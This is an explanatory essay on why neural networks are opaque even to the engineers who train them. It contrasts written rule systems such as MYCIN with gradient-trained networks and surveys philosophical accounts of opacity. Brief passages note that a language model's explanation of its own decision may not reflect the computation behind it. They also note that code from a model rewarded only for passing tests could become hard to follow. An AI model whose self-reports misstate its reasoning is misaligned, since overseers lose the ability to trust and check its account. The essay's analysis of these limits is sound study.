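# Why engineers do not fully understand the neural networks they train, and what this means for safety

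## How written programs and trained networks are made

A neural network is software that turns numbers into other numbers using a very large set of adjustable values, called parameters. Neural networks translate text, recognise faces and produce the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers do not choose the values of the parameters. They write a training procedure that runs through many examples and adjusts the values little by little until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to find out how trained networks work, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Nobody writes down how the finished network gets from a question to an answer, and in most cases nobody knows this in any detail.

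Engineers make most other software differently. The contrast is easiest to see in one small job done both ways, such as deciding which refund requests an online shop should approve.

### Refunds by written rules

A programmer working in the traditional way talks to the staff who handle refunds and writes down what they do as a list of rules. There might be four rules, which the program checks in order until one applies.

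1. If the customer received the item more than 30 days ago, refuse. (The supplier takes returns for 30 days; after that the shop bears the whole loss.)
2. If the refund is above $200, pass the request to a member of staff. (A wrong approval at that price costs more than a few minutes of somebody's time.)
3. If the item arrived damaged, approve. (The shop answers for damage in the post.)
4. If the item is unopened, approve; otherwise refuse. (The shop can sell an unopened item again.)

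Every rule has a reason that people can state and dispute. For example, a lawyer could object to the 30-day rule because local law gives customers longer for faulty goods, without knowing how the shop treats unopened boxes.

Suppose a customer's vase arrived broken while she was travelling. She opened the parcel on day 34, and the program refused her request. When she complains, the programmer checks the log, which records the rule behind each decision, and finds that the 30-day rule was responsible. Its author meant it for customers who change their minds, but it also applies to customers whose goods arrive damaged. Moving the damage rule to the top of the list would help this customer, but it would also let damaged goods worth more than $200 skip the staff check. Adding "unless the item arrived damaged" to the 30-day rule would avoid that side effect. The rules interact through their order,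 and the programmer can work out how by reading them before she changes anything.

Early artificial intelligence researchers built much larger systems this way. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University developed MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It used hundreds of if-then rules that the group had collected from specialists, and *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes a separate program that let those specialists update the rules. The doctor answered MYCIN's questions about the patient and could respond to a question by typing WHY.

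*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program prints its findings so far about the organism (its gram stain, its rod shape, its relation to oxygen) and then the rule it is testing, Rule 037. Given those findings, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY brings up Rule 003, which uses the family to work out the exact organism. The doctor can also type HOW to see where a finding came from. The finding about oxygen came from Rule 027, and for the gram stain the program prints "You said so", with the number of the question.

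The mechanism is simple. The group built every rule from a library of 60 basic elements and gave each element an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence. The program also recorded every goal it pursued, the rules it tried for that goal, and the condition on which a rule had failed. With such a record, the program can also explain why it did not reach a conclusion. University of Texas at Austin's *Explanation* describes how this works in EMYCIN, a general system that took over MYCIN's explanation features. EMYCIN finds the rules that would have led to the conclusion and reports the first false condition in each. For a customer who wants a refund on an opened but undamaged kettle, the two lines would read "item arrived damaged: false" and "item is unopened: false".

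WHY began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language, and at the weekly meetings the group noticed that an English version would help physicians too. A programmer looking for a fault and a doctor deciding whether to trust the advice both wanted to see the rule the system was using.

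MYCIN could not explain everything it did. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, which quickly ran into trouble. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. MYCIN could quote the rule but not justify it, because the program did not include the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN also tried its rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had happened to enter them, so if it asked about alcoholism before steroids, there was no medical reason for that order. Clancey adds that physicians often cannot say why the rules they follow are correct either.

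Written software can therefore contain unexplained rules and behave in ways that nobody chose. But someone wrote the tetracycline rule on purpose, and a pharmacology textbook could supply the reason missing from the program.

### Where the rules run out

The shop's damage rule is hard to program because the program must determine from customers' photographs whether an item arrived damaged. To a computer, a photograph is a grid of perhaps a million brightness values. Nobody knows how to write conditions on those values that distinguish a cracked vase from a vase with a pattern of thin lines. Chris Olah, a researcher who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, says in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that people cannot write a program that classifies images, but they can train a network to do it. The same is true of accurate translation.

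The shop might instead collect, say, 50,000 old requests, each with its photograph, the customer's details and the decision a member of staff made. It would then train a network to reproduce those decisions.

The network consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is called the neuron's activation. Neurons that work on the same inputs form a layer, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. In the refund network, the first layer receives the brightness values, the price and the number of days since delivery. The last layer gives a single number between 0 and 1, and the shop pays if it is above 0.5. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. They start out random, so the network's decisions are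 worthless at first.

### One step of training

To improve a network's parameters, engineers first need a measure of how badly it performs, called the loss. A common loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the desired output. Gradient descent then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

A network with one weight can illustrate a complete training step. Its output is the weight times the input. The weight is 0.5, the input is 2 and the target is 3.

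- The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4.
- The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when the weight changes. For this loss it equals 2 × input × (output − target), which is 2 × 2 × (−2) = −8. The minus sign means that raising the weight lowers the loss.
- The procedure moves the weight against the gradient by a fixed fraction, the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1 the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3.
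- The output is now 2.6 and the loss has dropped to 0.16.

Another step takes the weight to 1.46 and the loss to 0.0064, and further steps bring the weight closer to 1.5, where the output is exactly right. In a real network, the engineers' code uses the same kind of arithmetic, but computes the gradient for all the parameters at once. It usually averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and it repeats the step an enormous number of times.

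The step used the number −8, which gives a direction and a size but no reason. The 30-day rule exists because the supplier takes returns for 30 days, but there is no comparable reason for 1.3 or 1.5. The only justification for the value is that it fits the example.

With two weights, the result of training can depend on their starting values. Suppose the network has a second input with its own weight, and in all the training examples both inputs equal 2 and the target is still 3. Any two weights that sum to 1.5 now give the right output. If the weights start at 0.5 and 0, training at a suitably small rate ends at 1.0 and 0.5. If they start at 0 and 0.5, it ends at 0.5 and 1.0. Both networks have a loss of zero and give the same outputs on inputs like those in the training data. But when the first input is 2 and the second is 0, one network outputs 2 and the other outputs 1.

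In the shop's records, the two inputs might be "the photograph shows damage" and "the customer attached a photograph", if customers with broken goods nearly always attached one and other customers hardly ever did. The staff knew which of the two mattered, but nobody could work that out from the records alone, and how much the trained network relies on each may depend on the random values it started from. The programmer with the four rules did not have this problem, because she had to write either "damaged" or "sent a photograph" and could not write something in between without noticing.

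### How a language model gets its parameters

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, go through the same kind of procedure in several stages, with different examples and a different loss.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes the first and largest stage, which developers call pretraining. Researchers have no idea how to choose good parameter values in advance, so they start with random ones. They give the network a huge collection of text and one task, to predict the next word of any snippet. After each attempt a separate algorithm nudges the parameters so that the correct word becomes slightly more likely, and the whole process repeats trillions of times. (In practice the units are often pieces of words.)

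The usual loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that came next. If the text runs "the vase arrived broken" and the network gave "broken" a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; at 0.5, it is about 0.69. Nobody writes grammar rules or facts about vases and the post into the network. If training produces something that works like grammar, it is because this makes sentences easier to predict.

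After pretraining, a network continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question. In the next stage, a form of fine-tuning, developers train it further on conversations that people have written or selected as good examples. This stage can use the same loss function as pretraining, but it uses a narrower range of text.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes whole answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and gradient steps make the high-scoring answers more likely. The score often comes from a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For tasks with a checkable result, the score can come from the check itself, such as whether code passes its tests. Companies combine and repeat these stages in different ways and do not publish all the details. Each stage adjusts the parameters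 from the previous one, and nobody inserts a rule at any stage.

Instead of training its own network, a shop today might well give the refund requests to an already trained language model, with the four rules included in its instructions in plain English. In the written program, the 30-day rule was a line of code that the computer executed, but here it is part of the model's input, like the customer's message, and its effect depends on the parameters. The model may apply the rule correctly nearly every time, but if it approves a refund on day 40, no log entry will show which rule was responsible.

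The shop can ask the model why it made a decision and will get a fluent answer, which may well quote one of the rules. When a user asked MYCIN why, it printed the rule it was executing. The language model's answer is another output of the same network, so the shop needs separate evidence to tell whether it matches the computation behind the decision.

### What the engineers specify

It does not follow that engineers contribute little. For any trained network they write or choose

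- the architecture, meaning the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the pattern of connections;
- the data, including what to leave out;
- the objective, meaning the loss or the scoring procedure;
- the training code, with settings such as the learning rate.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives nearly the same list in a footnote to his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He says that developers set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the high-level training algorithm, and that the mechanisms inside the model emerge from these. Engineers do not write the parameter values, of which a large language model has billions or even trillions. The architecture is only a pattern of multiplications and additions until the parameters have values, so nearly everything that distinguishes a network that handles refunds well from one that produces nonsense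 is in those values.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* contrasts neural networks with cars. Engineers can design, assess and fix a car based on the specifications of its components. With a neural network, they design the algorithm that trains it rather than designing the network directly.

Put exactly, the difference is one of specification. Somebody specifies a written program part by part. Each rule or function has a job of its own, and the case that the whole program works runs through the parts: this one does its job, that one does its job, and together they cover the task. A network has a specification only for the whole. Training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss

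L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

small, where xᵢ is one of the N examples, yᵢ is the wanted output for it, and f is the network. The formula compares finished outputs with wanted outputs. No term in it assigns a task to the 4,017th neuron. Developers often add a penalty for large weights, but that penalty treats all weights alike and gives none of them a job.

The programmer could tell that the 30-day rule gave the wrong result for the vase by comparing the rule with what its author meant. A single neuron in the refund network cannot be wrong in that sense, because nobody meant anything by it. It only has an effect on the outputs, together with all the other neurons, and an engineer who wants to repair the network has to start from that effect.

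Each line of a written program normally has a purpose, even if the person who knew it has left the company. Amodei overstates the contrast with networks when he writes that an ordinary program does something because a human specifically programmed it in. Bugs are counterexamples, as is the order in which MYCIN asked its questions. Large written systems are also too complex for any one person to hold in mind, but this is a different problem from not understanding a network.

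Ordinary software can look just as opaque as a neural network once a compiler has turned it into the ones and zeros that the processor runs. In an interview in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah likens a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. He describes the aim of his field as working back from the weights to the algorithms. The comparison suits that task, but it leaves out that an ordinary program was compiled from source code that a person wrote, while the weights came from a training run.

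### "Grown, not built"

Researchers often describe this process as growing a network. "We don't program, we don't make them, we grow them," Olah says in the same interview. He compares the architecture to a scaffold that the network grows along, and the objective to the light it grows towards. Amodei compares the process to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher, told Quanta Magazine that it is like growing a tomato, which you can water and weed around and still have no idea how it works.

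The gardening analogy is right on the main point. Engineers influence a network through its architecture, data and objective but do not set its weights, just as a gardener influences a plant through its growing conditions but does not place its cells. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) makes the same point: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

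The comparison with growing a plant misleads if taken further. Quanta Magazine says that once training is under way, researchers are about as involved as a gardener watching a tomato plant grow. But engineers wrote the update rule in the worked step above, including the learning rate, and they can stop a run, inspect it, change the data and start again from a saved copy. They also have access to far more detail than a gardener, who cannot read the state of every cell in a plant. As the same article points out, researchers can read every parameter of a trained network and record every activation, which is more than any neuroscientist can measure in a brain, but they cannot fully explain what those measurements mean.

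Comparing networks to plants can also make engineers' lack of understanding seem more or less unusual than it is. Amodei calls it essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter that accepts the plant comparison, disagrees and points to the steam engine, which people used long before thermodynamics explained it. Useful machines can precede the theory that explains them, but the steam engine is only a partial precedent. Its builders lacked a theory of heat, but they knew what each valve and piston was for because they had put it there for a purpose. Engineers can state exactly what arithmetic each part of a network performs, because they wrote it, but they cannot say what most of the parts are for.

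How readable a network is depends partly on how engineers set up its training. This is the most practical objection to comparing networks to plants, because the comparison makes unreadability sound like a fact of nature. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports on language models trained so that most of their weights are zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections. This made it much easier to follow the models' circuits, the groups of connected parts that carry out a step of the computation, and the neurons in them often matched ordinary concepts. At a given size, however, models with sparser weights were less capable. Larger models improved the tradeoff between capability and readability, but keeping the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero parameters remained a challenge, and commercial language models have billions.

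## What it means not to understand a neural network

Some people object that engineers already understand neural networks completely, because they can open the file of parameters, they wrote the code that multiplies and adds them, and the computer follows that code exactly. On this view, a network is only matrix multiplication, so anyone who can multiply matrices can fully understand it. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computing a layer's weighted sums amounts to multiplying its inputs by a matrix of weights.

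The premises are true, but someone can understand how a network is built and trained without knowing what training put into its matrices. The blogger Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, accepts the premises and calls a language model "glorified autocomplete", but points out that all rivers are just water, and you can know this and still know almost nothing about a particular river.

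Suppose someone worked through a language model's calculations by hand. A model with 10 billion parameters needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each piece of a word it produces, or about 20 billion steps. At one step a second, without sleep, a single piece of a word would take more than 600 years. The person would end up with the output that a computer produces in a fraction of a second, plus 20 billion unlabeled intermediate results, and still not know why the model produced it.

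The philosopher Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, Weinberg said, "all you would have would be a mountain of computer tape", and you would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature in it. Physicists knew about temperature before they simulated water, but Humphreys adds that some simulations produce large-scale patterns for which people have to invent new descriptions. A trained network may well be closer to those simulations than to the glass of water.

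Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, co-wrote *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, which uses the example of a car's differential. This is the mechanism that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds in a corner. Someone who asks how it works wants to hear about gears, and an answer about quantum fields would be correct but useless. Saying that a neural network works by multiplying matrices is similarly unhelpful, because it describes every network of a given architecture equally well, including one with random parameters that can do nothing.

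### Four abilities

"Understand" is a vague word, so it helps to replace it with things that a person can or cannot do. Four abilities matter most for the purposes of engineering:

1. to say which computation inside the system produces a given behaviour;
2. to predict how the system will behave on unfamiliar inputs;
3. to predict what a change to the system will do;
4. to rule behaviours out.

The programmer who wrote the shop's four refund rules has all of these. She can trace a refusal to the 30-day rule, and she could work out from the text what moving the damage rule would do. She knows that if a clerk types a future delivery date, the number of days since delivery will be negative, so the program will skip the 30-day rule and go on to the next one. She can also show that the program never approves a refund above $200 on its own. Any such request either fails the 30-day rule or reaches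 the rule that sends it to staff, and both come before the rules that approve refunds.

The engineers who trained the refund network are in a worse position. Unless some of the 50,000 old requests had a negative number of days, no training example pushed the network's output for such requests towards any particular value. The engineers can run the network on a request with −12 days, but that tells them about only one input, and a useful prediction covers a whole range of inputs that nobody has tried. If they add 500 new examples of broken vases and train further, they cannot predict whether decisions about kettles will change too. They also cannot show from the parameters that the network will never approve a $900 refund for an undamaged item.

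Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a case in which researchers gained some of these abilities. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, classifies an apple as a phone if someone sticks a paper label with the word "phone" on it. According to Kästner and Crook, this error could not be foreseen from ordinary reliability testing, and a tool that highlights the label as the important part of the image would not explain why CLIP relies on it. Researchers then found neurons inside CLIP that respond both to pictures and to written text. This discovery explained the error and made it easy to predict what CLIP would do with other labels, but the researchers learned little from it about the rest of CLIP's behaviour.

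Each ability comes in degrees, and a person can have one without another.

### What philosophers mean by opacity

Philosophers usually call this lack of understanding "opacity". Most start from Humphreys's definition, which says that a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she could not know them all. The shop's program is opaque to a customer but not to the programmer, though it may become opaque to the programmer too once she has forgotten how she wrote it.

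Whether a system is opaque depends on which of its elements are relevant. Humphreys says that relevance varies with the kind of process, and that even in a mathematical proof one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. If every multiplication counts, a spreadsheet with a billion cells is essentially opaque to everyone, which seems too strict. Kästner and Crook count only the patterns that underlie a system's behaviour and matter for what the person is trying to do. On that reading, an element is relevant if somebody needs it to explain, predict, change or rule out something.

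Humphreys defines essential opacity as a result of the person's limits. Alvarado (2021) objects in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from those limits.

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) identifies three reasons people may not understand a system, as listed in Doboszewski and Elder's *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026): a company or state keeps it secret, people lack the technical training to read it, or it is too large and complex for even trained readers to understand. Burrell traced the third to a mismatch between machine learning, which optimises over an enormous number of quantities at once, and people, who reason on a much smaller scale and look for meanings.

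In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel asks what a skilled person with full access to a system might still not know about it. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
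- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data.

A person can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon and corrupt its data. Nobody would find that fault by reading the code, however well they understood it. Functional transparency can be missing even when anyone can read the code. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider keep only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second, and Creel reports that some of them considered using neural networks to do the sorting. They would then no longer be able to reconstruct why the system kept one collision and discarded another, a prospect some physicists called "a nightmare".

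Creel also explains why tracing a network's arithmetic is not enough to understand it. Given the weights and an image, a person could trace every neuron's response through the layers and predict the classification, at least in a smaller network. She still would not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. A machine learning system involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the network learns. Engineers have functional transparency for the first but not for the second.

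Florian Boge, in a 2022 paper that Doboszewski and Elder summarise, distinguished the opacity of how a network learns from the opacity of what it learns. Stein and Raidl (2026) make a similar distinction in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They use "prediction opacity" for not knowing which real-world patterns the trained network encodes, and "learning opacity" for not understanding how the weights develop during training, including broad features such as how fast training settles and where it ends up.

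Learning opacity is the more surprising of the two, because engineers have the code, settings and data of the training process itself and can repeat it, whereas a meteorologist has only an approximate model of the atmosphere. Stein and Raidl argue that this complete access does not give engineers what they call pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee the general consequences of a choice without doing the full calculation. They cite an experiment in which changing one setting of the distribution used to draw a network's random starting weights determined whether it learned a task. In another experiment, Koh and Liang altered one training image too slightly for the eye to see, and the trained network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images.

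These results show how little an engineer can tell by looking at what goes into training. They are weaker evidence about what better theories of training might predict. Stein and Raidl admit that what counts as a small change to the starting distribution is debatable.

### Which of these the engineers lack

People who complain about "black boxes" often mean several of these problems at once. Some of the problems do not arise for the engineers who trained the network.

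| What a person may lack | Name for it | Do the network's own engineers lack it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission to see the code and parameters | Burrell's secrecy | No, though outsiders often do |
| The training to read them | Burrell's technical illiteracy | No |
| An account on a scale that people can reason with | Burrell's mismatch | Yes |
| How the code performs the arithmetic | Creel's structural transparency | Mostly not |
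| What happened in a particular run | Creel's run transparency | In part: they keep records, but nobody has read all the training data |
| The algorithm that the network learned | Creel's functional transparency | Yes, apart from fragments |
| The patterns in the data that the network relies on | Boge's opacity of what a network learns; Stein and Raidl's prediction opacity | Largely yes |
| How training led to these parameters | Boge's opacity of how a network learns; Stein and Raidl's learning opacity | Yes, beyond the update rule |

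Engineers can know a pattern that a network relies on without knowing the algorithm that uses it. The shop's engineers might discover by experiment that their network approves nearly any request with an attached photograph, whatever the photograph shows. They could then predict many of its mistakes without knowing which neurons detect the photograph or how those neurons affect the decision.

### Secrecy, chance, size and unpredictability

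A very simple system can be opaque because it is secret. US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Doboszewski and Elder report that it is a black box because a company owns it, while its documentation suggests that complexity is not what makes it opaque. The company could make it much less opaque by publishing it. Publishing a large neural network helps far less. Several companies let anyone download the parameters of their language models, but the people who download them still don't fully understand how the models work, and neither do the engineers who trained them.

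Whether a chatbot's answers are random is a separate question from whether engineers understand its network. Chatbots often answer the same question differently because the software picks each next word partly by chance, using probabilities that the network computes. An engineer can set the software to always take the most probable word. The answers then become repeatable, apart from small hardware effects, but nobody understands the network any better. A random program can also be fully understood, as is a one-line program that simulates the roll of a die.

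Size makes a system harder to understand, but not impossible. A list of delivery charges for a million postcodes is a large file, but one sentence can explain how to use it because no entry affects any other. In a language model, nearly everything affects everything else. Gyges notes that each word of a generated poem depends on every word of the request, the words of the poem so far, and millions or billions of parameters. Individual neurons may not have separate meanings either, since the superposition hypothesis holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons. Speed is even less of an obstacle than size. Humphreys mentions that simulations run too fast for anyone to follow, but Creel replies that this is true of even the simplest calculation on a modern computer, and that people can check the calculation afterwards from the code and logs.

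It is easier to confuse opacity with unpredictability, because prediction is one of the four abilities. Stein and Raidl give the example of the logistic map, a formula that biologists use to model the size of a population from one generation to the next:

xₙ₊₁ = r × xₙ × (1 − xₙ)

With r = 4 and a starting value of 0.51, the tenth value is about 0.530. With a starting value of 0.52, it is about 0.996. Nobody can guess these results without doing the calculation, even though the formula is fully known. Its users know why it behaves erratically, and they can prove that a value between 0 and 1 will always stay in that range.

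The builders of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could have explained exactly what every number in it meant and, with some confidence, what changing that number would do, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*. But they could not have foreseen all its moves without running it. If they could, they would have been able to beat Kasparov themselves. They could still predict the kind of thing it would do, such as avoid losing its queen for nothing.

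People can also make good predictions without much understanding. Creel discusses a model by economist Ray Fair that predicts the governing party's re-election when the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust, but political scientists did not find the model a satisfying theory because it did not explain how the economy affects votes. Chatbot users are often in a similar position. After seeing a model handle thousands of requests, they can predict quite well how it will handle a similar one, but their predictions get worse as the requests become more unusual.

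### A weather simulation, a decision tree and an old code base

A weather simulation divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations from physics to compute how the temperature, pressure and wind in each box will change over the next few minutes, then repeats this many times. Under Humphreys's definition the simulation is "essentially opaque", since no human could examine and justify every step. A large neural network is also essentially opaque, so the definition does not distinguish between the two.

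Most numbers in a weather simulation stand for something its developers can name, such as the temperature in one box. The developers can often say which equation produced the rain, and they expect a warmer sea to put more moisture into the air before they run anything. Their understanding still has gaps, which are best documented for climate models, a close relative of weather simulations. Creel describes how developers join separate models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, then add "kludges", local fixes that make the combined model work for no principled reason. The philosopher Eric Winsberg, quoted by Doboszewski and Elder, writes that the features behind a climate model's successes and failures "are not always fully understood" by the people who make it. A climate model most resembles a neural network where its developers adjusted something until the output looked right.

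A decision tree, a different kind of learned system, processes an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, where each answer determines the next question, until it reaches a decision. Suppose the shop trains one on its old requests, and each request takes 20 questions. A member of staff can read off the 20 answers that led to any single refund decision. This satisfies a test by Zachary Lipton, which Creel discusses: a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time.

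Creel objects that one easy path does not make a whole system transparent. Otherwise a tangled program would count as transparent just because it immediately prints an error message for one bad input. A full tree with 20 questions on every path has 2²⁰ endpoints, or more than a million. Someone who read one path a minute, day and night, would need about two years to read them all and would still hardly have an overall view of the shop's policy.

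Even so, the large tree is much easier to work with than the network. If an engineer changes one question, the change can affect only the requests that reach that question. A short program can also check whether any endpoint approves a refund above $200. But the tree contains no reasons for its questions. Training may have picked "does the parcel weigh more than 1.37 kg?" only because it fitted the old decisions.

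An old code base can be opaque to everyone who works on it. If a bank has patched its payment system for 40 years and the original programmers have retired, today's staff may be afraid to change parts of it because they cannot tell what else would break. In Humphreys's terms, the system was more transparent to other people at an earlier time.

Even experts can miss faults in written code that they use constantly. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, computed the same function with two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that, according to Creel, the cosmology community had not known about. Once they knew something was wrong, they could look for a line that did not do what its author intended. The bank's staff can do the same, using names, comments and old manuals. Creel calls this sort of opacity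 an accidental result of the code's size and gradual growth. Removing it may take the bank years, but the staff know what the work involves.

### Code that nobody has read

AI systems now write a lot of ordinary software. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared code base in May 2026. This is Anthropic's own figure, and it doesn't show how carefully people read the code before accepting it. But it makes an extreme case worth considering, in which an AI writes a program that passes its tests and the company uses it without anybody having read it.

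Under Humphreys's definition, that program is opaque to everyone at that moment. It is not essentially opaque, at least if it is of moderate length, because a programmer can read it. Language models learned to program largely from code that people wrote for other people, so the result usually has functions with distinct jobs and names that indicate their purpose. If the AI wrote the shop's refund program as a list of rules, a reader could find the 30-day rule in a minute and would then have all four abilities, but nobody can do that with the parameters of the network that wrote the program.

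So unread code is not opaque in the same sense as a neural network, but some code is still hard to understand once someone reads it. In genetic programming, which Creel describes, a computer generates many candidate programs, keeps the ones that do best at a task, and then randomly mutates them and swaps parts between them. The winning program is often long and unintuitive, and people can have trouble working out what algorithm it uses even with the full text. AI-written code could also depart from human habits, particularly if training rewards a model for passing tests and ignores whether anyone can follow its programs.

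The amount of code is a more immediate problem. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in principle from systems that people could understand but in practice do not. It notes that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone can finish a full review of the previous version. Code that an AI writes faster than people can read it would be in the same position, because someone could eventually understand it, but too late to be much help to a manager who has to vouch for it today.

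There is also no author who remembers the reasons for each line of code, and somebody would have to check the model's explanation of a line, just like its explanation of a refund. Still, a reader can judge whether a line does its job without knowing what its author was thinking, and the programmers who wrote the bank's system may not be available to ask either.

### What researchers mean when they say it

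In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that "recent advancements" had "resolved" the black-box problem, which is that people do not understand how neural networks work. It made the same claim to the UK Parliament. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* recounts the responses. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of networks, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the statement, said that he had not proofread it and that it was "clearly incorrect". A partner at the firm later conceded, when pressed, that it was not true.

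Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, put the usual view in 2024: "it is quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Researchers who say this mean, roughly, that for most of what a large network does, nobody can identify the computation responsible, and that nobody can use the parameters to predict its behaviour in general or to rule out particular failures. They do not mean that the mathematics is mysterious, or that a network asked for a recipe might do anything. They accept that researchers have explained some behaviours, such as CLIP's mistake with the apple. The statement also does not imply that a network has a mind or is dangerous. Gyges and Yudkowsky both accept it, though they have very different concerns about language models.

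Opinions differ more on how large the gap in understanding is. Yudkowsky and his co-author offer a rough guess that, as of early 2025, research into the insides of networks had made between one fiftieth and one five-thousandth of the progress needed to solve AI's major problems.

Some philosophers go further and say that understanding may be out of reach. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, uses the title term for cases in which even experts cannot possibly know what a system might do. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice. However, one cause they give for opacity in principle is mathematics that nobody knows yet, and that kind of ignorance need not be permanent. They also argue that machine learning systems create part of their own programs without human oversight. This explains why nobody knows the result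 in advance, but people can still study it afterwards. Stein and Raidl are more careful and conclude only that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", because training would not be the same process without them.

Gyges offers a different reason for pessimism. If training makes a system so efficient that nothing in it is wasted, there may be no correct explanation shorter than the system itself. No one could then hold the whole explanation in mind. People might still explain a single behaviour, as researchers did with CLIP, if it depends on a small enough part of the network.

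## Why the inside of a trained network is hard to read

When researchers looked inside CLIP for the cause of its mistake with the apple, they found neurons whose function they could describe. More often, researchers find neurons that respond to a mix of unrelated things. There may be several reasons for this. A large network has too many parts for anyone to examine, and training does nothing to keep them easy to understand. A single concept may involve many neurons, and the effect of each neuron depends on the others. Some neurons may also respond to properties that people have no word for.

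Better tools could remove some of these obstacles but not others, so it matters which one makes networks hardest to read. Many researchers think it is the way networks spread concepts across neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that view, published an essay arguing that it was mostly wrong.

### The number of parts

GPT-2 XL, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards but has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A researcher who spent ten minutes labeling each one would need about 51,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work, and would still not know how the neurons work together.

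Machines can do much of the work of explaining neurons. In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons. The project covered the whole network, but nearly all the explanations were poor, so a shortage of labor cannot have been the main problem. Small networks are hard to read too. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account from 2023, notes that in networks with a few hundred neurons, a few respond to something simple such as a curve, but those in the middle layers are much stranger.

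Cammarata now thinks that larger networks can be easier to understand. In his experience, their neurons respond to a narrower range of things, which makes them easier to recognise. He compares interpreting a network to solving a crossword, where every solved word limits what its neighbours can be.

### A loss that ignores legibility

Because the loss compares only outputs, training does not favour a readable arrangement of neurons over an unreadable one that gives the same outputs.

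In one version of the refund network, neuron 1 has an activation of 1 if the item arrived damaged, and neuron 2 has an activation of 1 if the request came late. In another version, neuron 1 holds the sum of these two numbers, and neuron 2 holds damage minus lateness. The next layer can recover damage by adding the two activations and halving the result, and lateness by subtracting neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's and halving the result. With suitable weights, both versions make identical decisions. But an engineer who inspects neuron 1 in the second version will find that it responds to both damaged items and late requests.

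Mathematicians call this a change of basis, and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) treats neurons with several meanings as a consequence of it. The paper also explains that networks don't mix everything this way because the fixed function each neuron applies to its sum can make mixing cause errors. If that function replaces negative sums with zero, a late but undamaged parcel gives neuron 2 an activation of 0 instead of −1, and the next layer's formula for damage returns 0.5 instead of the correct 0. Training therefore pushes networks somewhat towards one meaning per neuron, but neurons with several meanings remain.

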